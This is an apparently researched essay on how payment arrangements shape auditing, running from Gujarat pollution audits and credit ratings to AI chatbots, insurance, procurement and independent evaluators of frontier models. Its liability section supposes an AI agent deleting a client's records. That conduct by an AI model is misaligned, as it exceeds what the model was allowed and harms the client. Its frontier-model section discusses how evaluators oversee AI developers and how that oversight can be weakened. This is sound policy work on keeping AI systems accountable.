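American medicine has several features that most AI markets lack. An insurer pays for a service that someone else chooses and a patient receives. Standard codes describe what the provider did, and providers keep records that an auditor can compare with their claims. Licensed professionals do much of the work and can lose their licences. The lessons from medical payment depend on these features to different degrees.

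| Lesson from medical payment | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| An organisation tends to drop a check that costs money and earns none | Someone else bears much of the harm |
| A payer can keep a check going by refusing to pay without it | The payer is too large to ignore, and both sides agree on what counts as the check |
| A payment can sustain a useless check for years, as it may have with mammography software | A third party pays the bill |
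| A payer can recover money for checks that nobody did | Records exist for each case, and the payer may inspect them |
| A professional may check properly even without payment | Training, licences and personal liability |
| A signature is poor evidence of a careful review | Nothing particular to medicine |
| Measured results seldom reveal rare harms | Each organisation has few cases, and nobody pools them |

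The problems in this table exist almost everywhere, but several of the remedies need an institution that other markets would have to build. An airline can save money by not checking its chatbot's refund advice, much as the eye clinic can by not rereading photographs. But no insurer pays the airline for each answer that an employee checks, and no standard code defines such a check. Useless checks may be less of a problem outside medicine, because a company that spends its own money on them has more reason to stop than a clinic that bills Medicare for them.

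### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best direct evidence on how to pay checkers comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. An auditor could lose their certificate for a false report and could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, but the plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

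In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it couldn't replace. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.

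These repeat measurements, or back-checks, affected pay in the second year. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

| Readings near the end of the second year | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
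| Airborne particles: auditor reported a level just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: back-check found a level just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system greatly reduced this but did not end it.

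Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned and paid them. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It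 had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment, so a truthful report could lead to a severe penalty.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, they would keep hiring those with a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks.

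The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, since some Indian states already used independent, randomly assigned audits for small public works. The blogger also doubted that a long and expensive trial was needed to show that such audits work better. This is a fair criticism of the study's novelty, but it matters less for AI, where a company that wants an outside check often still picks and pays the checker.

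Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed amount. According to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, India's national rules now also provide for random assignment, but auditors may not have enough capacity and independence. The experiment's effects may not fully carry over, because the researchers ran the back-checks themselves and a busy regulator may not keep them up.

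### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, just as plants in Gujarat used to pay for their audits.

Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after the switch. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from leniency, because it could expect a larger fee or because the issuer's credit was weak. This makes a general change in S&P's standards a less likely explanation, but the evidence comes from one company's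 history, not an experiment.

*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that, much later, both agencies settled with the US government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite another comparison, in which an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

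Charging investors instead of issuers for credit ratings doesn't reliably solve the conflict of interest. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that issuers pay with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Investors who already own a bond would also like its rating to stay high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports evidence that raters are likely to lean towards what their paying investors prefer, unless the rated company's own investors scrutinise the result.

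The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model by pointing out that higher-rated debt defaulted less often than lower-rated debt, even among mortgage securities in the financial crisis. That order could hold even if an agency inflated every rating by two grades.

This evidence suggests that who pays matters less than whether the payer can reward a convenient answer. In Gujarat, the researchers changed who paid the auditors, but also stopped plants from choosing their auditors and measured the auditors' accuracy, whereas the credit rating industry mostly changed only who paid.

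### Customer service: paying for closed conversations

Some vendors of customer-service AI charge for each problem the AI resolves. Intercom's agent, Fin, costs $0.99 per "outcome", on top of a small monthly plan. Decagon and Sierra also price by resolution, according to Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*. The business that uses the agent pays, and the billing rules determine which handovers to a human the vendor is paid for.

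| What happens in a conversation | What Fin charges |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and then says nothing for 24 hours | $0.99 |
| A frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration and hands over | Nothing |
| Fin hands over because the business's instructions for that procedure call for it | $0.99 |
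| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Fin removes the charge |

Fin's outcome-based pricing initially charged only for resolutions, so Fin lost a fee whenever it handed a case to a person. Fin now also charges for planned handovers, which removes that penalty when the business has foreseen that a person will be needed. Fin still loses the fee in unforeseen cases, where the AI's own judgement about when to stop matters most.

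The business can't be relied on to catch this, because it also saves money when a customer gives up quietly. Sacra estimates that a conversation with a human agent costs roughly $10 to $15. Suppose 1,000 customers a month leave without help. The vendor collects $990, and the business saves at least $10,000 in staff time. But if 100 of those customers go elsewhere, and each was worth $200 in profit, the business loses $20,000 and may never connect the loss to the chatbot.

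Intercom's Dave Lynch says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that users can see what Fin resolved, review it and "validate the value themselves". The business can therefore check for wrong answers, but it can't tell from a transcript whether a customer who stopped replying was satisfied. It could phone 100 of these customers a month, which would cost about $250 at five minutes each and $30 an hour. If 20 of them still had the problem, the true share among all customers who stopped replying would probably be between 13% and 29%. The pricing doesn't cover those calls, so they would be easy to drop when the support team is busy.

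None of this shows that Fin avoids handing customers over to a person. By default, it escalates when it detects frustration, and a vendor that kept customers from reaching a person might lose the contract. To show that pricing affects handovers, a study would need to compare them under different pricing, with the same software and the same type of customer.

Fin also sells an agent that screens sales prospects. Intercom charges $9.99 when it qualifies a prospect and $0.99 when it rejects one. This seems to create a stronger incentive to err in one direction, since Intercom earns about ten times as much by qualifying a doubtful prospect as by rejecting one. But a salesperson who calls the prospect will soon notice a bad match. Because the buyer sees this kind of error directly, it needs less outside checking than an error that affects a customer who has left.

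### Liability insurance: pricing the risk or refusing it

An insurer could make monitoring financially worthwhile by charging less to companies that do it. So far, insurers seem more interested in avoiding AI losses altogether.

Ordinary business policies used not to mention AI, so they might cover its mistakes by default. Fenwick, a law firm, writes that insurers now want to define what they cover, and that they more often exclude AI than promise to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. It is the broadest of three optional clauses that Policyholder Pulse describes, and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Jones Day (2026) expects that adoption could be widespread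 because insurers rely heavily on the office's forms, though cyber and property policies may still cover some losses. W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

These exclusions aren't yet universal. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) suggests that policyholders may have the most influence over how widely the exclusions spread, through what they buy and negotiate at renewal. Some insurers may also cover the risk for an extra premium, according to Carrier Management (2026).

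An insurance exclusion can encourage monitoring. Suppose a company expects $100,000 a year in claims over its chatbot, and monitoring would halve them at a cost of $30,000. If insurance pays 80% of the claims, monitoring saves the company only $10,000, at least until its premium rises. Without insurance, it saves $50,000, which is more than the monitoring costs. In the earlier payment model, the exclusion raises the operator's share of the loss. But this incentive is limited by the company's ability to pay. A start-up with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, even if its software does $5 million of damage, and without insurance the victims go uncompensated for the rest.

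A few specialist firms tie coverage to how well an AI system performs. Since 2025, Armilla has sold policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when a system performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. Customers need performance data to make a claim, which gives them a reason to keep measuring. There is little sign yet that mainstream insurers require such measurements or cut premiums for customers who make them.

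Insurers that do ask about AI oversight are likely to rely on the applicant's answers and check them closely only after a large claim. Competition could also end any oversight requirement. If one insurer demands quarterly tests, many companies will choose another that offers the same cover at the same price without them.

### Government purchasing: testing after delivery

Like Medicare, a government that buys AI is large enough to set conditions. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's benefits, the first requires agencies to test the AI beforehand, keep monitoring it, and stop using it if it doesn't meet minimum standards. An agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The second memo directs agencies to include terms for ongoing testing and monitoring in their contracts.

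Neither memorandum provides money for the work. The agency has to fund it from its own budget or pay the vendor for it through the contract price. Taxpayers pay either way, but the incentives differ. Suppose a vendor charges a fixed $2.15 million a year for a system and expects to spend $150,000 of that on testing. The vendor keeps whatever it doesn't spend on testing, as a hospital keeps what it doesn't spend on care under a bundled payment. If the agency instead pays the vendor $2 million and an independent tester $150,000, the vendor gains nothing when the tester does less.

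Verification is weaker than in Medicare because the office that bought the system usually decides whether it works, and a bad result would mean admitting to a poor purchase and finding a replacement. A waiver, a budget cut or a contract renewal that leaves out the testing clause could end the monitoring. The contracts for WISeR show that a public buyer can keep auditing AI-assisted decisions after the work begins, although they also pay companies for refusals.

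It is unclear how much testing the 2025 requirements have produced. Public figures on what agencies spend on testing after delivery are hard to find, and an agency whose contract allows testing may not have the staff to do it.

### Frontier models: who pays the evaluators

Donors pay for some of the most prominent outside checks on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier companies. Most of its money comes from foundations and individuals, and some comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months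 to August 2026.

METR therefore avoids the simplest form of the problem in Gujarat, where the audited company pays the auditor. But it does accept access to AI companies' systems and significant amounts of free use. An evaluator that loses access can't do its work, even if it has many donors.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent of the company, including financially and operationally. METR seems more independent financially than operationally.

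The terms of publication have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could veto their October review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. For METR's November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

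Anthropic used that right when METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

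*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is weak, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

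But METR's published findings don't read like those of a captive auditor. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic checked Jurkovic and colleagues' October review before publication and could have vetoed it, but the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions as a result. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

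Donors could also create a bias in the opposite direction. METR's donors presumably worry about AI more than most people do, just as investors who pay for ratings have their own preferences. METR's agreement that the risk was low is some evidence against this bias, but a handful of reviews can't settle the question.

Anthropic and the other companies that signed a White House accord have pledged to work with independent evaluators, so they would damage their reputations by cutting off evaluators' access. That risk may be enough to deter them in ordinary times, but it might not be if an evaluator wanted to publish something that threatened a major product launch.

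No one routinely repeats METR's work the way the engineering colleges repeated measurements in Gujarat. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, so one evaluator could in principle rerun part of another's analysis with the same access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Back-checks depend on repeatable tests. Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than measuring the same chimney again ten days later, because two experts may read the same evidence about a model and honestly disagree.

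### Four ways to pay for the check

Only one of the main designs for these markets has passed a randomised test, and that was for pollution.

| Design | Where something similar has run | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees, assigned auditors and back-checks | Pollution audits in Gujarat | A randomised trial found fewer false reports and less pollution |
| Withheld payment | Medicare's ACCESS programme | In use since July 2026, with no full-year results yet |
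| Separate budget for monitoring | Japan's add-on for managing imaging AI | In use, but without a good comparison of hospitals with and without it |
| Premiums tied to verified practice | Specialist AI policies cover something close to this | Mostly a proposal |

Pooled fees would suit a market with many similar buyers. Suppose 200 companies use AI for customer service, and a proper audit costs $8,000. Repeating one audit in five would add $1,600 per company, bringing each company's total to $9,600. Some authority would have to collect the money, assign the auditors and stop companies from opting out after a bad report. Pooling would be harder for frontier models because there are few developers and few qualified evaluators. Random assignment among three organisations would still prevent a developer from picking the friendliest one, but all three would know the developer well within a few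 years.

Bonuses for accuracy are harder to copy, because an auditor's judgement about AI can't always be checked against a known answer. A developer could give evaluators a test model with a deliberately hidden flaw, as a hospital might plant errors among its cases, and pay more to those who found it. This would measure their skill at finding that kind of flaw, which may differ from flaws that arise by accident.

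Withholding payment fits customer service well. A business that owes Fin $9,900 for 10,000 outcomes could hold back 20%, or $1,980. If 6,000 of the customers stopped replying, and a survey suggests that a fifth of them, or 1,200, still needed help, the business keeps $1,188 and pays the remaining $792. The vendor then earns no more from a false resolution than from a handover. The two sides would have to agree on who runs the survey, since the business pays less when it finds more customers who still needed help.

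A separate monitoring budget is the simplest option for a government agency or a large company, because it needs no new institution. It also means the monitoring team doesn't have to compete for the money that pays for the software. But whoever controls the budget can cut it the next year.

Discounts on insurance premiums may be too small to fund AI monitoring. A 20% discount on a $50,000 premium is worth $10,000, which would pay for basic testing but not for a $60,000 monitoring programme. Insurers also need to know how much monitoring reduces claims before they can set a sensible discount, and they have few years of AI claims to learn from. They could learn faster by offering the discount to a random half of willing customers and comparing the two groups' later losses.

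Disclosure could help all four designs at little cost. India requires credit rating agencies to reveal whether a borrower also buys other services from them, and for how much. *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures to compare ratings of the same borrower by agencies with different financial ties to it. If AI evaluators had to publicly disclose their fees, free access and other contracts, researchers could run similar comparisons.

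### Would liability or regulation work better?

A sceptic could say all these arrangements are roundabout. If the law made AI companies pay for the harm they cause, they would buy whatever checks were worth having, and nobody would need to design a fee for each one. Or a regulator could require the checks and punish companies that skip them.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in 1984. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. It works badly when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue. By those criteria, it is a poor fit for at least two of the markets here. A customer who loses $40 to a chatbot's bad advice won't hire a lawyer, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Liability looks more promising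 for mid-sized, traceable losses, such as when an AI agent deletes a client's records. Even then, a court must be able to find out what the software did, which requires the same logs that a monitoring programme would keep.

Regulation doesn't depend on victims going to court, but regulators still need accurate reports. Gujarat already had legal pollution limits, mandatory audits and severe penalties before the experiment, yet auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. When the company under audit controls the auditor's pay, mandatory audits can produce many false reports of compliance.

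The regulator could do more of the checking itself. According to Grantome's copy of the grant record, the same researchers tried extra government inspections in a companion study in Gujarat and found them a costly way to cut pollution, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. AI regulators might do better if they could test software remotely, although they would be competing with AI companies for people who can do that testing.

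The objection is right that paying checkers well isn't enough. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because an honest report could lead to a fine or a loss of electricity. An AI evaluator with secure funding, full access and freedom to publish would have little effect on a company that lost nothing by ignoring its reports.
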